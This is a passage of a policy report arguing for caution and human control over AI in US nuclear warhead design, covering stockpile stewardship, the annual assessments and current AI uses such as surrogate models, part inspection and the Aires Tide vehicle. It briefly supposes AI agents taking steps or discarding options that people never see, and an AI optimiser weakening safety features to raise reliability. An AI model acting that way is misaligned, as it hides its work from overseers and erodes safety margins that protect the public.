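# AI in nuclear weapons design and production: the case for extreme caution and human control

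## How are nuclear warheads kept reliable without nuclear tests?

The United States designs, builds and maintains its nuclear warheads through one government agency, three weapons laboratories and four production plants. It has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992. Its confidence that the warheads would work if a president ordered their use, and would not go off otherwise, comes from records of old tests, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, inspections of stored weapons, computer simulations and the judgement of specialists. *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning among the methods the agency uses to design, certify, sustain and assess its weapons.

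### Who designs and who builds

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy that Congress set up in 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), the Department of Defense develops and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines and writes the military requirements for the warheads, while the Department of Energy, through NNSA, designs, produces and maintains the warheads. Private contractors run all eight NNSA sites and employ about 59,000 people, by GAO's count. Around 2,000 federal employees oversee the contractors. Any plan for federal officials to check how the laboratories use AI would therefore start with roughly one official for every thirty contractor employees.

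Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear part of each warhead, and each has lead responsibility for particular types. Sandia, with sites in both states, designs the non-nuclear components and integrates the warhead with whatever carries it. Among the plants, Kansas City makes non-nuclear components, Y-12 in Tennessee works with uranium and lithium, Savannah River in South Carolina handles tritium, and Pantex in Texas assembles warheads and takes them apart. The eighth site, in Nevada, hosts experiments with hazardous materials. Although Los Alamos is a laboratory, it also produces plutonium components.

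A warhead begins with requirements set out in two documents, according to *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020), a Los Alamos account of the system. The Military Characteristics state what the Defense Department wants in safety, reliability and performance, and the Stockpile-to-Target Sequence lists the environments the warhead must survive. The laboratories then develop a design and test early units, a stage NNSA calls development engineering. The next stage, production engineering, focuses on how the plants will make the design repeatedly. The plants then build a first production unit and move to full-scale production. The program undergoes design reviews and production readiness reviews along the way. When NNSA published its *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024), the W87-1, a warhead for a new land-based missile, had entered development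 engineering, and the W80-4, for a cruise missile, had reached production engineering.

Qualification is formal proof that a component, material or process meets its specification. Certification is the design laboratory's formal judgement that the whole warhead meets its requirements. Both take time, and GAO reports that NNSA officials describe the present workload as the heaviest in three decades. This helps explain the agency's interest in tools that might speed up the work.

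### The end of explosive testing, and what replaced it

The last American nuclear test, Divider, took place under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992. *Developing the Annual Assessment* (Wallace, 2018), written while Wallace directed Los Alamos, counts it as the country's 1,030th test, while the Congressional Research Service gives a total of 1,054. A moratorium followed, and in 1993 the Department of Energy established the stockpile stewardship programme to maintain confidence in the warheads without nuclear explosive tests. Two years later President Clinton announced that the United States would negotiate a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty under certain conditions. One was a stewardship programme strong enough to support high confidence in the stockpile. Another, according to Shalles, was that the president would be prepared to leave the treaty, and so be able to resume testing, if the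 Secretaries of Defense and Energy reported that they could no longer certify a warhead type critical to deterrence. The United States signed the treaty but has never ratified it.

Certifying a nuclear warhead as reliable has always depended on expert judgement, even when nuclear tests were carried out, according to *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025). George Miller is a former director of Livermore who, as a designer, was responsible for more than a dozen tests. He writes that there were never enough tests to yield reliability statistics, and that hardly any stockpiled weapon was tested in the form the military would use. Experts weighed the test results together with calculations, non-nuclear experiments and the size of the design's margins (how far expected performance exceeds the requirement). On this account, experts still certify warheads by judgement, but with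 different tools now that testing has ended.

Scientists still rely on the results of past nuclear tests. Los Alamos National Laboratory keeps a classified library with tens of millions of records. The laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* quotes the coordinator of its yearly assessment, who calls the library "the starting point every year". New experiments add to this record. In hydrodynamic experiments, scientists replace the plutonium with a material that cannot sustain a chain reaction. In subcritical experiments, they use plutonium but stay short of a self-sustaining reaction. In 2025, the Congressional Research Service counted 34 US subcritical experiments to date, and NNSA plans to conduct about three a year by the end of the decade. Scientists also use large lasers and pulsed-power machines to reproduce some of the extreme conditions of a nuclear explosion.

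Other evidence comes from the weapons themselves. In 2023 the stockpile held 3,748 warheads, built or refurbished roughly 28 years earlier on average, according to NNSA's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*. Each year technicians bring at least one weapon of every type to Pantex for examination and non-nuclear testing. An anomaly that might affect safety or performance, whether from design, manufacture or ageing, leads to a "significant finding investigation", in which engineers look for the cause, assess the consequences and recommend a correction. In flight tests, crews fly a real delivery system carrying a representative warhead in which engineers have replaced the nuclear package with measuring instruments, according to NNSA's *Stockpile Surveillance and Assessment* (2022).

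Simulation brings this work together. Miller estimates that supercomputers have become about ten million times more capable in thirty years. Designers once had to adjust a simulation to fit each test separately, but they can now use one approach to match broad families of warheads. He acknowledges that no single approach yet reproduces the whole test record. Validation, which means checking a model's predictions against real measurements, is limited because every American measurement of a complete nuclear explosion dates from 1992 or earlier. Scientists can still gather new data on materials, components and parts of the physics.

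Mark Schneider argued in 2025 that this is not enough. He said that reliability has declined without tests, that stewardship is like putting aircraft into service without ever flying them, and that the laboratories have acquired a vested interest in reassuring answers. Miller wrote his paper in reply. He answers the technical points in detail, but he helped to build the programme, and he acknowledges that most of its successes remain classified. He supports an extensive outside review of the evidence, the last of which was in 1999. He also says that the approach holds as long as changes to a warhead stay well grounded in the old test data and leave sufficient margin, a condition that matters a good deal for AI. The programme is only now beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from anything tested. Miller sees overconfidence as the main risk at the laboratories, because the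 people making the judgements may not understand what they do not know.

The halt in nuclear testing is a policy that a president can reverse. In October 2025 President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he had asked for, as Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. He had addressed the order to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons, while the Department of Energy constantly tests them in non-explosive ways. In March 2026 the State Department's senior arms control official told senators that the administration had made no decision, and did not rule out full underground explosions (The Straits Times, *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*). That same week the nominee to lead US nuclear forces endorsed the latest yearly certification and saw no need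 for warhead tests (Navy Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright agreed in May but said the president might choose to test anyway (ExchangeMonitor, *Wright*, 2026). The underground blast that NNSA (2026) announced on 30 September was not a nuclear test; it used chemical explosives to help improve the detection of other countries' tests. If the president did order a nuclear test, the Nevada site is supposed to be ready within 36 months.

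### The annual assessment, step by step

Every year the heads of the three laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, must assess whether each warhead type they are responsible for is still safe, reliable and effective. Officials and newspapers often call this assessment a certification too, but strictly, certification is the design laboratory's confirmation that a warhead meets its requirements.

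The annual warhead assessments began with President Clinton's 1995 announcement, and Congress wrote them into law in 2002. The requirement is now in section 6117 of Title 10, *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*. Older documents still cite its predecessor, section 2525 of Title 50, which a 2025 law repealed.

Shalles describes the cycle as Los Alamos ran it in 2020. In January, NNSA sends the director a tasking letter and a schedule. Programme managers at Los Alamos and Sandia then draft a report on each of their warhead types. They summarise the inspections, flight tests, simulations and unresolved problems already on record and compare them with the requirements, without running new calculations or experiments. Three drafts circulate between mid-March and early July. The second goes to NNSA, Livermore and the joint military and civilian group that manages the warhead.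 Los Alamos and Sandia sign off the final text in late July.

Meanwhile, a red team that the director appoints in February reads the drafts, interviews staff, challenges the conclusions and reports in August. By law, it must include experts from both of the other laboratories. Separately, teams from Livermore make their own assessments of the four Los Alamos types and brief the Los Alamos director, also in August. By statute, these cross-laboratory teams have access to all inspection and underground test data and are responsible for doing independent calculations and experiments. The law requires red teams but only permits the NNSA Administrator to establish cross-laboratory teams.

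The director then writes and signs a letter. Los Alamos works to a deadline of 30 September, two months before the legal deadline of 1 December. At Sandia, Laura McGill signed hers on 22 September 2025, according to Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director ‘absolutely confident in the stockpile’* (2025). The director must state in the letter whether any underground nuclear test is necessary, and which tests might be useful but not necessary. The director must also summarise the critics' findings, comment on the adequacy of the "science-based tools and methods" behind the assessment, and identify anything that makes an accurate judgement harder. Congress added cyber assurance to the clause on tools in 2021, according to the notes on the repealed version, the U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress*. The current text does not mention AI, but a director with doubts about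 a piece of AI software could report them under that clause.

Strategic Command makes its own assessment of the stockpile. It holds a meeting on the stockpile each June, and a panel of retired weapons experts advises the commander, whose letter is due by 1 December. By 1 February the Secretaries of Defense and Energy must send all the reports to the president "without change", together with their own conclusions and any comments. Wallace stresses that nobody can alter the specifics of a laboratory director's letter once it has been issued. The president must forward everything to Congress by 15 March. If he does not, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the defence committees by 30 March. The whole package is classified, so the public learns the overall conclusion but little of the reasoning behind it.

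Miller, who took part in the process for years, calls the reviews intense and the reviewers true peers. He also notes that all the assessments use the same set of data. The reviewers' independence comes mostly from who they are and which calculations they choose to repeat. If a wrong result enters the shared record, whether from an AI system or another source, it reaches all of them.

### What the word AI covers

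A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by people. An email spam filter, for example, learns to recognise junk mail from messages that users have marked as junk. A surrogate model is a learned system trained to imitate a slow physics simulation and give its answers quickly. A car maker can train one on thousands of airflow simulations, then use it to estimate the drag on a new body shape in seconds. A language model is a learned system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, like a chatbot that drafts letters. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools and running programs. To plan a holiday, it can search for flights, compare prices, fill in the booking form and try another airline if the payment fails.

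Surrogates and agents can go wrong in different ways. A surrogate imitates a simulation rather than the warhead itself, so it can match the simulation perfectly and still be wrong about the weapon wherever the simulation is wrong. An agent may also take steps that the person who receives the finished work never sees.

### Designing, building and ordering use

Arguments about AI and nuclear weapons often conflate three decisions that different people make at very different speeds. Laboratory scientists decide over years how a warhead should be designed. NNSA and its plants decide whether a part or finished unit is acceptable, and whether work can go ahead safely under the plant's safety basis (the approved analysis of its hazards and controls). Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, acting through nuclear command and control (the people, rules and systems for deciding on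 and ordering nuclear use), and might have only minutes to decide.

Using a surrogate model in weapon design gives AI no means of ordering a launch, and the laboratories can easily rebut critics who suggest that it does. A government's promise that a human will always decide on nuclear use also does not limit how much of design and production it can hand over to AI. But design and use are linked in one way, because a president who considers using a weapon, or threatens to, relies on the laboratories' judgement that it will perform as they have said.

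### Other nuclear states

Nearly all of this detail comes from the United States. NNSA calls its openness "unique among the world's nuclear weapon states", and the public record gives little reason to dispute that. Britain works closely with the American laboratories under a mutual defence agreement, on subjects that include predictive modelling and production. Russia's last acknowledged explosive test was in 1990 and China's was in 1996. The Straits Times reported that Washington accuses both of secret underground tests since then, that both deny it, and that some experts have challenged the accusation. Far less is public about how either country assesses its warheads each year and who has to sign the assessment. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2026), Russia has conducted fewer tests than the United States, and China far fewer. If so, their designers have fewer past explosions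 against which to check simulations, or machine-learning systems trained to imitate those simulations.

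## What is AI already doing in warhead design and production?

Staff at the American weapons laboratories already ask a commercial AI model technical questions on a classified computer, and they use surrogate models to speed up simulations. Sandia is introducing AI to help inspectors find flaws in parts. In May 2026 the laboratories flew a test vehicle that an AI model had largely designed. As far as the public record shows, AI agents that would take a warhead from design through production to certification are still only planned. Most of that record comes from NNSA, the Department of Energy and the laboratories, which all have an interest in promoting their programmes.

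Work to use machine learning on weapon components began before today's language models existed. Smith (2019), in *Machine Learning (ML) Infrastructure and Applied Research for Nuclear Deterrence*, reported that Sandia was moving its machine learning research into production, including the qualification of components as built. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023) is a plan written by staff from all three weapons laboratories and NNSA. It sets out the goals of NNSA's simulation programme for AI at each stage of a warhead's life, from discovering new materials to inspecting old weapons.

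Ahrens and colleagues acknowledged that the main difficulty was a shortage of experimental data. Complex learned systems typically need tens of thousands to millions of training examples, and the laboratories have few full-scale experiments and a limited number of underground tests. The plan was to fill the gap with simulation output. They also wrote that, until researchers had dealt with problems such as bias and unexplained predictions, the laboratories would have to restrict AI in high-consequence decisions to validated solutions or workflows that kept a person involved. They wrote this in 2023, two years before the laboratories had a leading commercial language model on a classified machine.

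### Searching old records

Searching old records involves the least delegation to AI, because a scientist can check the original page. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one AI platform. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, issued in February 2026, listed 26 problems for the platform, including the archive of eight decades of nuclear research, much of which exists only as notes, prints and photographs. The department wanted software to read the pages, turn drawings into models ready for simulation and link them to the results of old tests.

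That goes beyond search. A scientist who runs a simulation built from a report may never look at the page, and so may miss a smudged figure that a reader could see. The department did ask for quality checks as part of the work.

Ahrens and colleagues proposed, as an example for the 2024 fiscal year, a conversational "knowledge assistant" for weapon designers. The laboratories would make it by further training existing language models on classified data. It would help new staff in particular to learn what their predecessors had done.

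In 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory brought in a finished commercial product. The laboratory announced a partnership with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to install OpenAI's models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff arrived that May with armed guards and locked metal briefcases holding the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds.

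By 28 August 2025, Los Alamos had moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine, and the laboratory listed plutonium ageing and protection against biological threats among its uses. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of NNSA, spoke more generally of using AI to analyse diagnostic data, improve experiment design and run facilities better.

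Keating visited in January 2026 for Vox. Officials would not let him query the system but told him that staff use it from their desktops, much like any chatbot. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, said that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". According to Keating, the model has access to some of the country's most sensitive scientific data on nuclear weapons, although the laboratory keeps other data on tapes outside any accessible network. Nobody has published how many of its answers concern weapons work or how often staff check them.

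NNSA has since moved further towards commercial computing by authorising its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, working with Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The cloud will support Genesis, and an NNSA spokesperson said no other cloud had received agency-wide approval to process this type of classified data. NNSA's Administrator, Brandon Williams, said the agency had been the world's leading customer for high-performance computing for thirty years, but private investment in AI now far exceeds the government's. He said its procurement cycles of five to seven years were too slow to keep up.

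For decades the laboratories wrote their own simulation programs and could inspect every line. Now they also use o3, which OpenAI trained, though they can study how it behaves.

### Standing in for a simulation

The Department of Energy's *AI* page lists surrogate models, which speed up stockpile simulations, as a present use. The work includes digital twins, computer copies of existing weapons that engineers use to predict ageing and possible faults. The page describes NNSA as only "exploring" AI for the rest of a weapon's life, such as new materials and manufacturing. The distinction matters because official descriptions of AI often fail to separate what the laboratories do from what they hope to do.

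Ahrens and colleagues wrote that surrogates had given answers up to a thousand times faster than direct simulation "with only limited degradation in accuracy". At that rate, a day-long calculation would finish in under a minute and a half. A designer could try far more variations of a part and compare them for reliability, lifetime, cost and ease of manufacture. To make up for scarce data, engineers can also build physical laws into the model or its training, so that it is less likely to give an answer that, for example, violates conservation of energy.

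Ahrens and colleagues did not quantify the lost accuracy. It matters more if nobody checks the surrogate's results with the full simulation, because the errors then go uncorrected. If a designer uses a surrogate to pick ten promising shapes out of ten thousand and then runs the full simulation on those ten, a small error matters little, though the designer may lose a good shape that the surrogate scored badly.

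They also expected AI to help engineers reduce design margins in environmental specifications before experimental data became available. Engineers add these margins when they do not know exactly how severe conditions such as heat and vibration will be. They are different from the nuclear performance margins that Miller treats as a condition for doing without tests. Still, engineers would be relying on a prediction to reduce margins that they had added because they lacked measurements.

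### Inspecting parts

Sandia's ceramics project is the best-documented use of AI on parts for actual weapons. Sandia makes ceramic components for several weapon systems, and inspectors have examined each finished part under a microscope for up to an hour, looking for fine cracks, chips and voids. In an earlier Sandia report, *Automatic Detection of Defects in High-Reliability Components*, Potter, Garland and colleagues (2022) wrote that people's readings of X-ray scans are hard to reproduce and can easily miss subtle flaws, and they proposed deep learning as a remedy.

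Sandia National Laboratories' *AI’s eyes to help with component inspections* describes a new inspection process. Technicians scan the ceramic billets from which they make components, so they can discard a bad billet before spending money on it. They will also inspect finished components from images instead of through a microscope. Optical equipment records the surface, and acoustic equipment checks for flaws underneath. The software marks anything that looks unusual, and an operator decides whether each mark is a real defect. Sandia planned to have the system running by early autumn 2026 and hopes to offer it to other weapons sites.

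Jesse Adamczyk, the engineer in charge, gave more detail in *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026). The software divides each image into small patches and compares them with patterns learned from earlier images. The operator sees the raw image beside the marked one and can overrule the software. If neither the operator nor the software can settle what a mark is, the part comes off the line for closer examination.

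The team wants to cut inspection time from about an hour to minutes and raise recall, the share of real defects caught, above 99%. Adamczyk's rule of thumb for visual inspection across industry is roughly 80%. If that figure also measures recall, meeting the target would reduce missed defects from about one in five to fewer than one in a hundred. Neither figure was measured on Sandia's production floor.

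Rare defects are harder because the team has hardly any examples of them. Some kinds, such as discoloration or foreign material from an earlier stage of processing, might appear in one part in a thousand or fewer. The team has made some defects itself by hitting parts with a hammer or marking them. This is a sensible way to get test cases, but hammer damage may look quite different from a flaw that arises in processing, so a high score on artificial defects would not show how well the system finds natural ones.

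The operator may also miss defects that the AI misses, although Adamczyk says the operator will catch them. The software ranks images by how abnormal they look, which lets the operator reject a bad part quickly but puts a defect that the software has missed near the bottom of the list. Training on the new system takes about a week, compared with one to two years for manual inspection, so Sandia is relying on people with less practice to find the defects in images that the software rates as normal. Adamczyk says the AI is not fully trusted "yet", and he expects a push to take the human out of the loop, perhaps years from now, if results stay good.

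Other Sandia engineers are applying AI to design documents. In Sandia Lab News's *Early-career engineers leading an AI project for nuclear deterrence*, three of them describe an assistant that would review the digital definition of a part and correct simple mistakes, such as missing parameters, before they cause delays. A second tool would flag sensitive information before a file goes to an outside manufacturer, but would not replace the normal classification review. The team also wants AI to turn written requirements into elements of a systems model, a structured description of how a system's parts fit together. NNSA has funded the work, which the engineers expect to take a couple of years.

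### Aires Tide

The laboratories let AI propose the design of Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that engineers fill with instruments and drop or launch to measure the conditions a weapon would meet on its way to a target. NNSA (2026) announced the vehicle on 24 June as the first tangible demonstration of Genesis.

Williams (2026) gives the fullest account of how the flight test vehicle was designed in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, published in War on the Rocks in September. According to the article, an industry team spent most of a year at Los Alamos getting its commercial model to work on Venado. The company had licensed the model to the laboratories with safeguards adapted to national security work, and the computers have no connection to outside networks. Laboratory engineers entered the specifications for the vehicle and its payload and got back thousands of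 initial options. Simulations on El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer, narrowed these down, and the engineers and the model then refined the design over several rounds. People made the final selection and checked that the design met the original requirements.

A Kansas City facility in Albuquerque then 3D-printed the body in metal. In May the laboratories dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet over an army proving ground in Utah, and NNSA called both flights successful.

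NNSA claims that Aires Tide was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". It did not name the conventional vehicle it used for comparison or publish costs and dates for either. In War on the Rocks, Williams estimates that building test vehicles in-house might cut the cost of each flight test tenfold, from $1–2 million per vehicle. The figures may differ because NNSA's covers development and his covers a single test. Both come from the agency that ran the project. *NNSA Unveils Aires Tide, Its First AI-Designed Flight Vehicle*, in the trade publication 3D Printing Industry, repeats the agency's ratios and adds that NNSA has yet to show the method works beyond one proof of concept.

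It is also hard to tell how much of the saving AI produced. Williams himself credits cheap materials, printing the entire body at once and freedom from the armed services' crowded test schedule. An engineering team with the same printer but without AI might have saved much of the money. NNSA also did not say whether "seven times faster" counts the months the industry team spent installing the model. It may be fair to leave them out, since the laboratories can reuse the installation, but readers need to know whether they were counted.

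Williams writes that Aires Tide's "principal designer was another machine", while in NNSA's announcement he spoke of keeping human judgement at the centre. Both descriptions can be true. People wrote the specifications and chose the winner, but only from designs that the model had generated and that had passed simulation. If a better design was among the thousands eliminated in simulation, the engineers probably never saw it.

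Williams concedes that Aires Tide is not a weapon, but he presents it as a model for building complex systems quickly. The comparison with warheads is weak, mainly because the laboratories could test Aires Tide completely. They dropped it, recorded what happened and could compare the data with their predictions. If the design had been bad, they would have lost a fairly cheap vehicle and learned something. Nobody has tested a complete American warhead in that way since 1992. A warhead must also survive every environment in its Stockpile-to-Target Sequence and may sit in storage for decades, whereas Aires Tide had to work on only two days in May. Aircraft designers also check the physics of falling bodies against new measurements all the time.

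The project showed that the laboratories can run a commercial model on a classified computer, connect it to their simulations and get a design that a factory can make and that flies. This method is useful for test vehicles, and probably for other parts that engineers can test cheaply and often.

### From design to production, in one loop

The Genesis plans would use AI agents across the whole sequence. *Scientific American*'s "Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons" counts seven of the 26 challenges from February 2026 as concerned with nuclear weapons and national security. An eighth challenge concerns materials for weapons.

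The most ambitious of them dealt with the handover from the laboratories that design warheads to the plants that build them, which the Department of Energy described as slow and inefficient. The department proposed a "nuclear security enterprise twin" made up of surrogate models, digital copies of production lines and AI agents. When a designer changed a part, the system would work out how this affected manufacturing, adjust the design and try again in a closed loop. The department also wanted an "AI-integrated Certification Environment", in which NNSA would move from documents to "model-driven decision-making". Its conditions included validated models with uncertainty estimates, people in the loop and auditable controls.

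The word certification matters because experts set out their reasons for that formal judgement in the documents behind it, and others challenge them there. The February text did not say which part of the judgement would remain with a person. A system that only keeps design files and test results consistent would raise few objections, but one that assembles the case for certifying a warhead would be a much larger step.

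The materials challenge would hand the most choices to AI. AI would screen candidate materials by simulation, direct robotic laboratories to test them and automatically assemble the evidence packages that sites use for qualification. The stated aim was to "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing". AI agents would also invent and test methods of purifying plutonium and pass only the best ones to scientists for review, which the department said would shorten months of work to days. The scientists would not see which methods the agents had rejected, or why. Under another challenge, agents would schedule experiments at NNSA's facilities and steer the experiments while they run, with approval gates and logs. A third would use AI to draft safety analyses.

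The Department of Energy later issued a second edition, *Genesis Mission*, with contributions from more than 15 federal agencies. Its weapons challenges no longer include the certification environment, the enterprise twin or the separate challenge on safety paperwork. A broader item on experiments, design and production covers much of their content. The tools it describes would be "human-supervised" and would keep "weapon professionals responsible for high-consequence technical judgment". The materials challenge no longer mentions automatic qualification packages or says that agents would invent purification methods, but the workflow would still invent the methods and show scientists only the best ones.

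But the same edition adds a challenge, shared with the Department of War, to shorten the development of components and whole systems for both conventional and nuclear weapons "from years to months". AI agents would turn requirements into simulation set-ups, prepare and adapt the simulations, design experiments and sort the results, so that experts could concentrate on the most important data. Designers and physicists would monitor and direct the work through coordinating software. The department lists certification among the steps to automate or streamline, so it has kept the ambition even though it dropped the label.

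The later edition has firmer wording about people and a tighter timetable than the February edition. Neither edition specifies how many hours a specialist should spend on a design, or what would happen to the timetable if the specialist wanted more time. If development took only months, a review that now takes months would become the slowest step, and managers would have a reason to shorten it.

Some small pieces of this are under way. NNSA-funded projects listed by Sandia Lab News include agents for the life cycle of 3D-printed products and a set of agents that turn computer-aided designs into simulations. There is no public evidence that the laboratories have joined such pieces into the loop the department described, or used such a loop to certify a warhead.

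### Other nuclear states

American documents contain little about AI in other countries' weapons programmes. Ahrens and colleagues list Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and France's Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission among the existing partners of NNSA's simulation programme. They do not describe which machine-learning systems either organisation uses on its own warheads, and a computing partnership could cover a good deal besides AI.

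Officials describe a contest with Russia and China. Ahrens and colleagues hoped that AI would help the United States outpace competitors' programmes. The Department of Energy's later edition refers to adversaries' "clear intent" to speed up their weapon development, and Williams writes of a "capabilities race" with both countries in science and manufacturing. These statements explain American motives, but they do not show whether Russian or Chinese designers use AI for any particular task.

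### The technical case for AI

Herbert Lin, who researches international security at Stanford University, sees AI in weapons work as the next step in a long history of computing. "AI is just another way of doing computers," he told Scientific American, and since computers can be applied to everything, AI can be applied to everything in weapons. He places the possible uses on a range from benign, such as running a grammar tool over a memo on nuclear policy, to stupid, such as putting AI in charge of launching weapons, which he says nobody is proposing. The magazine puts the Genesis plans in between, with the handover from design to production nearer the alarming end.

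Staff at Los Alamos tend to talk about AI as another tool for calculation. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to help run the laboratory's particle accelerator, told Keating that it is "just more math". The laboratory's history gives this view some support. Keating recounts that in 1943 Nicholas Metropolis and Richard Feynman set people with desk calculators against punched-card machines on the same problem. The people kept pace with the machines for two days before tiring.

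Lin's argument is a good answer to the view that AI has no place near a weapons laboratory, but it is less help in deciding which jobs to hand over. An expert can in principle find a mistake in a conventional program by reading its rules. A learned system has no such list of rules, and an agent also chooses which steps to take. Lin warns against treating AI as an oracle that can tell people the truth. He was discussing how to judge possible attacks, but the warning applies just as well to design.

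The practical arguments are stronger. NNSA has a heavy workload and too few specialists. Williams argues that advanced weapons have often depended on rare talent, citing a British bomb of the Second World War designed by one engineer, Barnes Wallis. If AI can produce a sound first draft, engineers can spend their time on the hard parts. There is also a good case for using AI on the archive, because experienced people have retired, the country cannot easily repeat the old tests, and paper and film decay. "No doubt there's interesting stuff in there they haven't found," Lin says.

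Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, also hopes that AI will lead to safer weapons and safer work. He mentions explosives that would not react if dropped and materials less toxic to the people who handle them, both of which many critics of nuclear weapons would welcome.

NNSA's facilities can run only a limited number of experiments, and in its February edition the Department of Energy complained of backlogs and slow analysis. Software that helped scientists pick the most informative experiment, and analyse it before the next one, would teach them more about how their materials and components behave for the same money. The department also expects AI to reduce the number of costly physical tests, but that would leave the laboratories with fewer measurements against which to check the AI. The department lists both better-chosen experiments and fewer tests as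 benefits, without distinguishing them.

There are almost no published measurements of these gains. The public figures for the inspection project are targets, those for Aires Tide are ratios without a baseline, and those for the surrogate models give a speed but no error rate. The laboratories may well have better figures in classified files.

AI might also worsen the shortage of specialists in the long run. Keating points out that junior scientists learned their craft by doing the routine work that AI can now do faster. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of Lang's office and a contributor to the 2023 strategy, told him that the laboratory must "be intentional about how we train the next generation of scientists". The strategy's assistant for designers was meant to help new staff learn more easily from past work. The laboratories will not know for years whether new staff learn to judge a design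 by questioning an assistant, or only by working through many designs themselves.

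## What happens when a warhead is designed or built with a flaw?

How much caution AI calls for in this work depends on how much harm a mistake could do. The worst outcome would be a warhead that detonates without an order. A crash or fire can also break a weapon open and spread plutonium without a nuclear explosion. This happened in B-52 crashes in Spain and Greenland in the 1960s, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

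A flawed warhead may fail when a president orders its use. As long as nobody knows about the flaw, the warhead deters as well as a sound one, because deterrence depends on what an adversary believes. The flaw does harm if a president acts on the belief that the warhead works, or if an adversary learns of the flaw first. Officials who wrongly trust one warhead type may also retire another that could have replaced it.

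The laboratories can also wrongly conclude that a sound warhead is flawed, which could build pressure to resume nuclear testing. In the best-documented recent cases, though, engineers found the problem before the weapon reached the military and spent a year or more fixing it, which delayed the weapon.

### Why tests cannot prove a one-in-a-million risk

The United States has had numerical limits on the risk of accidental nuclear detonation since 1968. In normal conditions, such as storage and transport, the probability must be below one in a billion over a weapon's life. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, it must be below one in a million per accident. If an accident sets off the weapon's conventional explosive, the chance of a significant nuclear yield must also be below one in a million.

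Testing alone could not confirm that warheads meet the limits on the risk of detonation, which are one in a million per accident and one in a billion per warhead lifetime in normal conditions. If the probability of detonation in an accident is p, the chance that n warheads all go through accidents without detonating is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than p, engineers need that chance to be 5% or less, so n must be about 3/p. For a limit of one in a million, they would need three million accidents without a detonation. If they destroyed all 3,748 warheads in the 2023 stockpile this way and none detonated, they could only claim a risk below about one in 1,250, which is 800 times the limit. To confirm the limit for normal conditions, they would have to watch three billion warheads through their entire lives, whereas the stockpile peaked at 31,255 in the late 1960s,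 according to NNSA.

Engineers therefore have to build the safety case from evidence about individual parts. If a weapon has two safety barriers that fail independently, each in one accident in a thousand, both will fail in one accident in a million. Engineers can test each barrier a few thousand times, which is enough to check the individual failure rates. But if one accident in 10,000 causes a fire that defeats both barriers, their failures aren't independent, and the true risk is about a hundred times the one-in-a-million limit. Separate tests of each barrier could miss this, so the safety case depends on people having anticipated the fire.

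By the same arithmetic, if a learned surrogate model gets all 10,000 trial cases right, we can conclude only that its error rate is below about one in 3,300 for cases like those tried.

Safety competes with reliability, because each barrier that stops a warhead going off by accident must open correctly when the president gives the order. Engineers can measure reliability in repeated tests, but they will almost never observe a one-in-a-million accident. An AI system that improved a design by learning from test results would get plenty of feedback on whether the weapon works and almost none on whether it is safe in a rare accident. Unless people set the safety features as fixed requirements in advance, the system might weaken them to make the weapon more reliable.

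### Goldsboro, 1961

AI played no part in the accident or the production failures described here, so any claim about what a machine-learning system would have done is an inference.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed, according to Latin Post's *Two Nuclear Bombs Could Have Destroyed North Carolina Town in 1961* (2014). Both bombs were set to "safe", according to a declassified Sandia report summarised in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014). But the force of the break-up caused mechanical actions that normally required a person, and the fuzing sequence, a step towards arming, began in both.

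One bomb landed intact. Its arming switch prevented a detonation, but that switch was highly vulnerable, according to the Archive's text, reposted in History News Network's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*. The crash moved the other bomb's switch to "armed" by the time it hit the ground. That bomb could have detonated if the shock had not also damaged the switch contacts, according to Boing Boing's *new truths revealed about 1961* (2014).

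Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the near-detonation of a nuclear bomb in North Carolina in a 1969 report. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*, he concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented "a major catastrophe" and that the bomb was not safe enough to fly on airborne alert. The 1968 standard required that a switch left as the only protection fail in fewer than one crash in a million.

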